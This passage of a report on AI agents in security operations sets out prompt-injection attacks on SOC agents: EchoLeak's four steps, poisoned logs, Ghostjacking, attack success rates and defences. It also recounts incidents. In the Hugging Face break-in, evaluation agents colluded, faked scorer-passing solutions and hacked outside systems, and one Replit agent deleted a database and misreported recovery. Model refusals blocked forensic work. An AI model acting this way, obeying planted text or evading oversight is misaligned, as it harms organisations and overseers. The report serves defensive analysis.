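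OpenSec probably overstates the problem somewhat. Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to use them. No human analysts took the test for comparison, and analysts sometimes isolate the wrong machine too. A high overall score doesn't show that a model is safe, because Barnes gave a point for each correct containment, took off only half a point for a wrong one, and took off nothing for letting the attacker continue. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest score despite acting wrongly in 65% of incidents.

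The incidents also included prompt injection, which is text planted in the emails and logs so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7% of cases, and complex or multilingual ones in at most 10%. Text that fitted the context of the incident worked best, in 15% to 25% of cases. Barnes counted a success only if the agent took an action using a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain to block. An attacker could use planted text to make a company's defences cut off one of its own suppliers.

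### Newer models and unfinished repairs

The models tested in OpenSec are now about a year old. Later tests measure different things, so they can't show whether newer models act with more restraint, but they identify other ways containment can fail.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on copies of the disks from ten compromised computers. Each model had to find what the attacker had done and write a repair plan. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. Opus 4.7 scored 79% on detection and 66% on planning, and GPT-5.5 scored 71% and 36%. The plans mostly failed because they were incomplete, not because they proposed wrong actions. A typical plan killed the malicious program but didn't replace the passwords the program had stolen.

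An incomplete repair, like an incomplete patch, leaves the attacker a way in after the company has stopped looking. Wang and colleagues didn't carry out the plans, so the results don't show how much damage the plans would have done. They had three AI models, including Opus 4.7 itself, grade the plans.

Opus 4.7 also refused to work on one of the ten computers, which was infected with a worm, because its safety rules treated the task as dangerous. Wang and colleagues left that case out of the model's average. Counting it as zero would lower the detection score from 79% to 71%. A company that relies on one model could discover such a refusal in the middle of an attack, so it should find out in advance which kinds of incident the model won't handle.

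Removing a compromised account can do damage even when the account is correctly identified. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test in which defending agents could remove user accounts that an attacker had taken over. The attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and removing it broke the machine. Another machine ran without monitoring software for the whole evaluation, so the agents couldn't see what happened there. The researchers also credited their agents at first with stopping an attacker that was doing nothing, and noticed the mistake only when they compared the agents with one that never acts. A company should likewise compare a containment system with doing nothing before crediting it for a month without incidents.

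Splitting the work between agents creates another gap. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated response team in which an analyst agent correctly identified the second of two network gateways as the compromised machine. The lead agent had isolated the first. The analyst agent objected and cited its evidence, but the lead agent did not change its decision, and the final record listed the wrong gateway as contained.

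The field evidence on containment is even thinner, but it also suggests that agents act too readily. Analysts in the university SOC deleted the tool's recommended action in nearly a third of tickets and never added one it had left out. Vendors are nonetheless selling systems that act alone. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts without waiting for a person. Given Canale's results on stated confidence, a buyer should ask how the vendor calculates that confidence.

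### When speed is worth the mistakes

Canale's simulation compared automatic containment with human review. The automatic system contained 17 attacks with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and needed six human reviews a day. Sending every alert to a person contained 32 attacks with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day.

Whether human review or the automatic system is better depends on how quickly attackers finish. Suppose each attack does damage at a steady rate until it is contained or ends after T minutes, and the median delays apply to every attack. For the 32 attacks, human review allows 32 × 28.7, or about 918 minutes of damage. The automatic system allows 17 × 8.9 + 15 × T. The two are equal when T is about 51 minutes. If attacks take between nine and 51 minutes, the automatic system does better even though it misses nearly half of them. If they take days, as they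 did at Target and Equifax, human review is far better. For attacks that last longer than half an hour, using both would be better than using either alone, as long as people still review whatever the machine leaves alone.

This comparison leaves out wrong actions. Two of the automatic system's 16 daily actions were against harmless activity, and the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. A real company of 200 people might have one a week. If harmless activity that resembles an attack were just as common there, the system would still take two wrong actions a day, or 14 for each attack it could have stopped. Taking 14 laptops a week offline for ten minutes each would be a nuisance, but doing the same to 14 servers would be a reason to turn the function off, as most of FireEye's customers did.

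## Attacks on the automated defender while it runs

In Canale's simulation, the system took two wrong actions a day without anyone provoking them. Real attackers can cause mistakes deliberately. A security agent, meaning an AI system that investigates alerts and can act on its conclusions, is unusually exposed because it has to read material attackers produce, including their emails, file names, malware code and the log entries their activity creates. It also has powers worth taking over. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists quarantining computers, revoking passwords, blocking traffic and changing access rules.

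Many systems either read strangers' messages, as a customer service chatbot does, or can take disruptive actions such as disconnecting a factory, as an administrator's script might, but not both.

An attacker can reach the agent with almost no effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that companies log suspicious requests by design, including details the sender controls, such as the web address requested or the username tried. A single request can therefore carry both an attack and text meant to hide it.

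### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI system reads, and it can also target AI systems outside security. A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's screening software approve it.

SQL injection is an older attack that looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by having the website send its own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

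David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. They can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. Pandey and Bhujang's 2026 results support this argument, since the strongest defence they tested still let through about 12% of attacks.

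### Entry points added and removed

| Entry point added | How an attacker could use it | Entry point removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | Plant instructions in an email, log entry, file name or malware | An analyst who falls for phishing or a convincing phone call |
| Its credentials | Steal the key or account it logs in with | Analysts' passwords and open sessions |
| The tools it can call | Get it to use a permitted tool on the wrong target | An analyst who misuses the same tools for a bribe |
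| Its stored memory | Plant a false note that a certain kind of alert is harmless | A worn-out analyst who closes familiar alerts unread |
| The people who can instruct it | Deceive or bribe one person and gain the agent's full reach | A larger group of staff with standing access |

The right-hand column lists real weaknesses. Nobody can bribe a machine, and it works as well at 4 a.m. as at noon. Human fatigue may also be getting worse. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in SOCs rose 685% between February and June 2026 and that 94.1% were noise, so an analyst would close about 16 noise alerts for every real one. But a company that keeps some analysts for difficult cases will still have some of these weaknesses.

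When an agent replaces an analyst, the worst new risk is probably manipulation through the text the agent reads. Manipulating an analyst takes social engineering, which staff training can counter, but anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try to steer it. Dykstra calls this route "larger, cheaper to reach, and less familiar". Attackers can also rehearse on a copy of a commercially available model, which they can't do with a particular analyst. An analyst who gets three strange phone calls in a morning will probably mention it to someone, while an agent that handles each alert separately won't connect repeated attempts unless its designers provided for that.

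The damage from stolen credentials depends on what they give access to. According to Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, companies tend to give pilot projects broad access and rarely review it later. In one of Patel's examples, an AI analyst at an unnamed financial firm searched payroll records without approval during a phishing investigation. No attacker was involved, but one who took over the agent would have had access to those records too.

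Tools that connect to hostile machines can expose their credentials. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how a machine targeted by ARTEX, an AI penetration testing tool, could run code in the part of the tool that holds its credentials. A company's own AI penetration tester could have the same weakness, and some of the machines it tests may already be under an attacker's control.

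Adding memory is appealing because agents lack local knowledge, such as knowing about the students' network tunnels at the university SOC. If the tool there could store notes, it would raise fewer false alarms, but an attacker who planted a note or used the same kind of tunnel could go unnoticed on every shift. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research teams demonstrated four attacks on AI agents, including poisoned memory, within ten days in July 2026.

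Patel warns that many SOCs don't record whether a person or the AI initiated an action. Sharp, the Ubiquiti developer, had to alter logs to make colleagues look responsible, but an insider in one of these SOCs could ask the agent to do the damage and blame the software.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in four steps:

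1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, but reads like a request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection filter misses it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter meant to remove outside links misses this one.
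4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The software should load images only from approved sites, but the request goes through an approved Microsoft service.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a typical trigger would be a question about leave of absence, if the attacker had written the email about that topic. The email could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most a broken image.

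Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. The exploit targeted a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

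Copilot is not a security agent, but the flaw shows that a read-only assistant can still leak data. Copilot couldn't send emails in this attack, but it needed only access to confidential data and a way for its answers to trigger an external request. A SOC assistant usually has access to confidential data, since logs and case notes contain personal data and sometimes passwords.

A SOC might not see such a leak. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring at the user's company might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

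### Planted text in logs: what tests show

Pandey and Bhujang tested whether text in log entries could mislead an AI analyst. For each test, they generated 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in the malicious ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The most effective text either falsely claimed to come from someone in authority or imitated the log's structure so that the entry seemed to end with an official verdict.

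| Defence | Malicious entries labelled harmless (false authority) | Misleading summaries (false structure) | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Same, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed options | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The average attack success rates make the defences look stronger than they are, because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. An attacker would choose the most effective kind for each task, and against the defence with the lowest average would succeed 33% of the time for labels, 38% for summaries and 20% for recommendations.

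The summaries are especially worrying for a company that relies on human approval. With no defence, false structure made 96% of them misleading. They left out the attack, played it down or indicated that no action was needed, but none explicitly called it harmless. An automatic check for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of these summaries, and so might an analyst who read only the summary. The model was old and the logs artificial, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a current product.

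Unlike GPT-4o mini, which could only write text, the agents tested in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) could run commands. Eight models investigated faults in cloud systems whose logs contained planted commands, usually disguised as routine repair steps. Shah's software intercepted the commands before they took effect. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of 160 trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 52.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

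Even Sonnet 4.6, which didn't copy the planted command, issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials, compared with none in 50 trials on logs without planted text. The text therefore seems to have influenced it. It had recognised an injection in 72% of trials, so spotting an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials without planted text, so attacks don't explain all of its dangerous commands.

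Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none. Both detected the same texts outside a log, so ordinary log formatting was enough to hide them.

In August 2026 the security startup Tenet demonstrated an attack that reaches an AI agent through the record of a blocked request. Cloudflare's firewall, which protects websites, blocks a malicious request and records it word for word, including the text the attacker planted in it. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent follows the planted text, changes the company's website settings to send visitors to the attacker's site, and reports the problem as solved. The attack worked nine times out of ten, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

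The agent in those trials was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The same model never issued a planted command in Shah's tests. The two set-ups differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet also had an AI agent refine attacks by studying the target's refusals. A good score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. Tenet found at least 48 organisations whose set-up might be vulnerable, including six in the Fortune 500. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them look serious, and neither news report mentions a victim.

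### What real attackers have tried

Real attackers have planted text in malware, mostly to stop AI tools from analysing it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case, a half-finished program that appeared in June 2025. It contained an instruction for the AI to report that it had found no malware. The two OpenAI models the researchers tried ignored the instruction and continued the analysis.

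A later, subtler attempt came in June 2026, when a group of malicious packages appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. One file began with text about weapons in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The text was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code, as Opus 4.7 had refused to work on the computer with the worm. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reproduces the finding that conventional detection still worked and the trick threatened only tools that rely on a language model first. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that AI scanners had failed outright.

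The same month, researchers at the security company SentinelOne analysed a program that steals data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired logins, full disks and similar faults, meant to make an AI tool treat its session as failing and stop. The report doesn't say whether this worked. Conventional scanning was not a safe fallback, because none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus products, had flagged the program when the researchers wrote.

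These cases are evidence of intent rather than of successful attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a successful injection into an AI analyst would leave a closed ticket that looked like any other false alarm.

### Turning the defence into a weapon

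An attacker can also try to make the agent take unnecessary action. Planted text can name an innocent target, which worked in up to a quarter of cases in OpenSec. The attacker may not need planted text. Repeated wrong passwords can make an executive's account look under attack, and a fake email in a supplier's name can make the supplier look malicious. If the system responds by locking the account or blocking the supplier, the attacker has used the company's own access to interrupt its business.

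Suppose an intrusion produces ten alerts and planted text works independently on each one. The text must work on all ten to hide the intrusion. Even at the 68% success rate with no defence, the chance of that is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. It only has to work once to provoke a harmful action, and at a 15% success rate the chance of that is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. In practice, wording that fools a model once will probably fool it again, so hiding is easier and provocation harder than these figures suggest. An agent that reads all ten alerts together could also close them all because of one planted text. The calculation is still a reason to limit the power to act more strictly than the power to close alerts.

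Provocation also undermines the 1% threshold for isolating a laptop, which was set on the assumption that $500 mistakes would be occasional. An attacker who can make 1,000 laptops look suspicious could cause $500,000 of disruption, ten times the loss from one missed intrusion.

A company can cap automatic isolations, for example at 20 an hour. This limits the damage from isolations to $10,000 an hour, but an attacker can use up the cap with decoys and then attack a 21st computer. Someone must be available to handle any cases beyond the cap. Exempting critical servers from automatic isolation prevents an attacker from using it to shut them down, but makes them a better place for the attacker to hide.

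An attacker may simply want the company to switch the system off. Most of FireEye's customers switched theirs off because of ordinary false alarms, and an attacker could get the same result by provoking false alarms for a few weeks.

### Defences and what they leave open

Because filters miss some injections, David C recommends limiting what a misled system can do. The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Shah notes that an agent that can only read logs can't be made to run an attacker's program. It can still close a real alert or write a false summary. It can also leak data, as Copilot did, so it needs a block on outside connections too.

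A stricter version lowers the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that has read an outsider's email would have that outsider's rights, normally none. Its author acknowledged that the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. In a SOC, an agent that reads the attacker's log entries would lack the rights to contain the attack. A single agent therefore could not fully automate the work, but a system that gives the power to act to a separate part still could.

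Fixed rules in ordinary software can check each action, whatever the model concludes. Shah suggests allowing reads automatically, requiring a person's approval for changes, and blocking changes to access rights and arbitrary commands. Such rules would have stopped the agent in Tenet's demonstration from redirecting the website without approval. But they can't verify that a permitted action has the right target. A rule that lets the agent block domains also lets it block a supplier's domain, unless the company keeps a list of domains the agent must never block.

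Human approval is less reliable if the approver relies on the agent's account of events. Analysts in Bono's trial tended to accept the agent's false "safe" verdicts. The approver should see the original log entry, clearly marked as text written by an outsider, before the agent's recommendation. Reading the entry takes time, which may cancel much of the speed that justified automation.

Separating the model that reads the evidence from the program that acts on it preserves more of that speed. The model fills in a short form with a verdict from a fixed list and the name of a computer. The program, which never sees the attacker's text, decides what to do, so an instruction in a log entry can't reach the tools directly. The model can still fill in the form wrongly. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority got 33% of malicious entries labelled harmless even when the model could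 choose only from fixed options. The program should therefore require a second sign of compromise that doesn't come from the same text, such as an alert from the computer itself. An attacker who controls the computer can fake that alert too, but then isolating the computer is the right response.

Using two agents adds little protection if the first can pass free text to the second. Tenet sent a false error report to Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. Sentry's AI agent presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding, and a coding agent received the finding and ran the attacker's program, according to SC Media. The second agent had no way to detect that the suggestion came from outside.

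To counter malware that tries to stop the analysis, defenders should run conventional detection before the language model and treat a refusal or crash as suspicious. Otherwise the attacker's file goes through because the analysis failed. Sending every refusal to a person is safer, but it lets an attacker flood the remaining analysts.

David C also recommends logging the agent's inputs, outputs and failed actions, because attackers will usually need several attempts to get their wording right. These logs help catch an attacker who practises on the company's own system. But Tenet refined one of its attacks in a laboratory, with one AI session attacking another, and an attacker who did the same would leave no failed attempts in the victim's logs.

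## When security agents cause the incident themselves

An automated defender can also do harm when nobody has tried to mislead it. In the largest known case of AI agents doing so, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, in July 2026. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week.

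### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The internal model did most of the damage.

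The test included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined quickly.

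The investigators inferred from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automated scorer. The agents didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they put most of their effort into making false solutions look genuine. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

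In their reasoning, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but many joined anyway because it might help the other agents on the board.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or the software it distributes.

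### The warnings OpenAI had

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
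| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals other agents tampering with its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the evaluation |

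OpenAI's monitoring failed during the attack itself, never alerting the researchers running the evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But software had raised useful alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and people decided what to do about them. On 27 June they knew that agents were using a message board and let the run continue. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the board's significance when testing resumed. People at OpenAI were therefore in a position to stop the agents but underestimated what they were seeing.

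OpenAI later shut down the research model and stopped training it, and it rebuilt the systems the agents had entered.

### What people and machines did at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automated system that uses a language model to pick real threats out of its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

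The staff first tried commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Opus 4.7 refused in a similar way when asked to clean up a worm, though not during a live response. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anybody can download, and ran it on their own machines.

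People closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and called in outside specialists. The case is good evidence that machines can detect and analyse an intrusion, but it doesn't test automated containment.

Hugging Face may have needed a better way to alert its staff more than it needed a machine that acts alone. The intruders spread over a weekend, and the company wrote the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week". It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the signal hadn't done so this time. In Canale's simulation, human review took about half an hour. If someone at Hugging Face had seen an early alarm that quickly, they would have had roughly 12 hours before the agents gained administrator access to several clusters.

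### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

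Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The persistence that makes a model risky also makes it useful, because a model that gives up at the first error message can't investigate anything.

The best-known case had a different cause, a gap in the agent's instructions. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude sent a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*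 (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote them had not thought of this case, which is the usual problem with listing what an agent may not do.

The website marked the tip as spam, which kept detectives from wasting time on it but also meant that nobody noticed it. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the "two-month" delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

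Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff discovered in August while preparing files for METR.

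### The deleted database at Replit

The clearest case outside testing involved a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin wrote publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

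The agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but Tsegai and colleagues also found that empty results led the agents they tested to dismiss real attacks. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, but if he had believed the agent, the data would have been permanently lost.

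Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Separation is a better safeguard than Lemkin's instruction, because the agent could delete the database whatever it was told. A company takes the same risk if it tells its security agent never to isolate the factory server but gives it an account with permission to do so.

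### Agents compared with human insiders

Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview treats it as a separate danger when a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. Such a model nearly fits the definition of a malicious insider.

| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Their own account, often with more rights than the job needs | The account its owner provides, plus any credentials it finds |
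| Motive | Mostly convenience or money | Finishing a task, or getting credit for finishing it |
| Speed | Snowden copied documents over about nine months | Under 13 hours from one machine to several clusters |
| Number of copies | Usually one person, occasionally two or three | About 700 in the Hugging Face attack |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prison, reputation | Little or none, though the developer can retrain or withdraw the model |
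| Traceability | Logs and interviews, with motive often a guess | Written reasoning, but far more of it than people can read |

The number of copies matters most for a SOC. An agent that oversteps its authority once in every 10,000 alerts, which would be an excellent record for a person, would do so about 110 times a year at 3,000 alerts a day and about four times a year at 100. Copies also tend to make the same choice in the same circumstances, whereas a company would be very unlikely to hire 533 analysts of whom more than 480 would join a break-in on hearing about it.

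This also affects who should approve an agent's actions. An agent on the Hugging Face message board would have been a bad choice to approve another agent's actions. But when OpenAI had a separate model review the dangerous actions from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of them. Unlike the agents on the board, which had a task to finish, the reviewer was there to judge the actions. Using a human approver doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Liu and Gold of CNN report that in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran with weakened safeguards, models used social engineering to pressure a human approver.

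Agents are easier to investigate than people in one way, because they write out their reasoning. Investigators could read the agents' own statements that the attack was out of scope, and Sharp left no such record. But about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The investigators also had to use AI for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits. One of the models they used had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that they didn't think it had deceived them but couldn't confirm this.

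Deterrence works differently on agents than on people. Sharp went to prison, and other developers can learn from that. Agents on the message board risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. A threat to shut them down would probably have had little effect, since each run was going to end anyway. But an AI developer can retrain a model and change every future copy, which no employer can do to its staff. A company can also test an agent in the same tempting situation a thousand times before giving it any access.

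Calling an agent an "insider" can also shift blame from the people who set it up. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the phrase "going rogue", who argued that Anthropic's agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. That is fair for the tests in which Claude had wrong information about where it was, but it fits the Hugging Face case badly, because those agents recognised in their reasoning that they had left their task. Even there, OpenAI chose the tasks, the persistence and the lack of safeguards. Unlike an employee, who can sometimes be the only person at fault for a theft, an agent always has somebody else responsible for how it was trained, instructed and given access.

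### Do these cases apply to deployed security tools?

Most companies will never ask their security software to attack anything, and they won't switch off its safeguards. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent that makes three searches before judging an alert has less opportunity to misbehave.

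After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial coding agent could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI has a financial interest in that result and measured it on one kind of test. A 100-fold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have struggled to share work as the 700 did, but a single agent caused the damage in the Replit case.

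The impossible task is the part of the Hugging Face attack that carries over best to security work. Many security alerts can't be resolved because a log is missing, a machine is offline or the agent lacks permission to look. A company that rewards its agent for settling every alert creates the conditions that preceded the attack, on a much smaller scale. The agent might close an alert without evidence or use somebody else's credentials to get the evidence.

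Patel's example of an AI analyst that searched payroll records fits this pattern. But outsiders cannot check it, so it is an anecdote, mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

The well-documented failures in live security operations involve older automation. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software made it quarantine a core Windows file, which left many computers restarting repeatedly or cut off from their networks. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts from customers' computers. CrowdStrike's 2024 outage also began with a faulty update, not an attack. None of these products chose its own actions, so the incidents show how much damage a trusted security tool can cause but provide little evidence of how often an AI agent would overstep.

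An agent's mistakes may also be harder to recognise. If it isolates a healthy server, the company may record the incident as an ordinary outage. Hugging Face initially had no way to tell whose agents had attacked it. A company should therefore keep its agent's logs somewhere the agent can't write to.

An organisation can also test whether an agent oversteps before giving it any power to act. It could give the agent 1,000 alerts with the decisive evidence removed, then count how often the agent reports that it can't reach a conclusion and how often it tries an unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control that could run during and after such a test. When Anthropic's classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

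Even if the agent never overstepped in 1,000 independent trials, that would be only moderately reassuring, because its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, 5% of which can't be resolved, would have an incident roughly every two days.

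## Tampering with the training pipeline, the updates and the maker

A company that tests an agent on 1,000 alerts learns how it handles those alerts, but not whether somebody has trained it to behave differently on an alert outside the test. That person could have tampered with any part of the training pipeline, meaning the data, training runs, tests and updates that produce a model and keep it current. A human analyst can also have hidden loyalties, but that analyst works for only one employer, while a corrupted product goes to every customer.

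### Clean source code, corrupted program

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide a backdoor where nobody reading a program's code would find it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the compiler, the program that translates code people can read into instructions a machine can run. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each version translates the next. The trick has three steps:

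1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can still see this.
2. Add another alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the copy.
3. Translate the altered source once, install the result, and put the original source back.

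From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code produces another corrupted compiler, which produces a corrupted login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that rules out almost all software. The narrower lesson is that a buyer who inspects a product has not checked the tools that made it.

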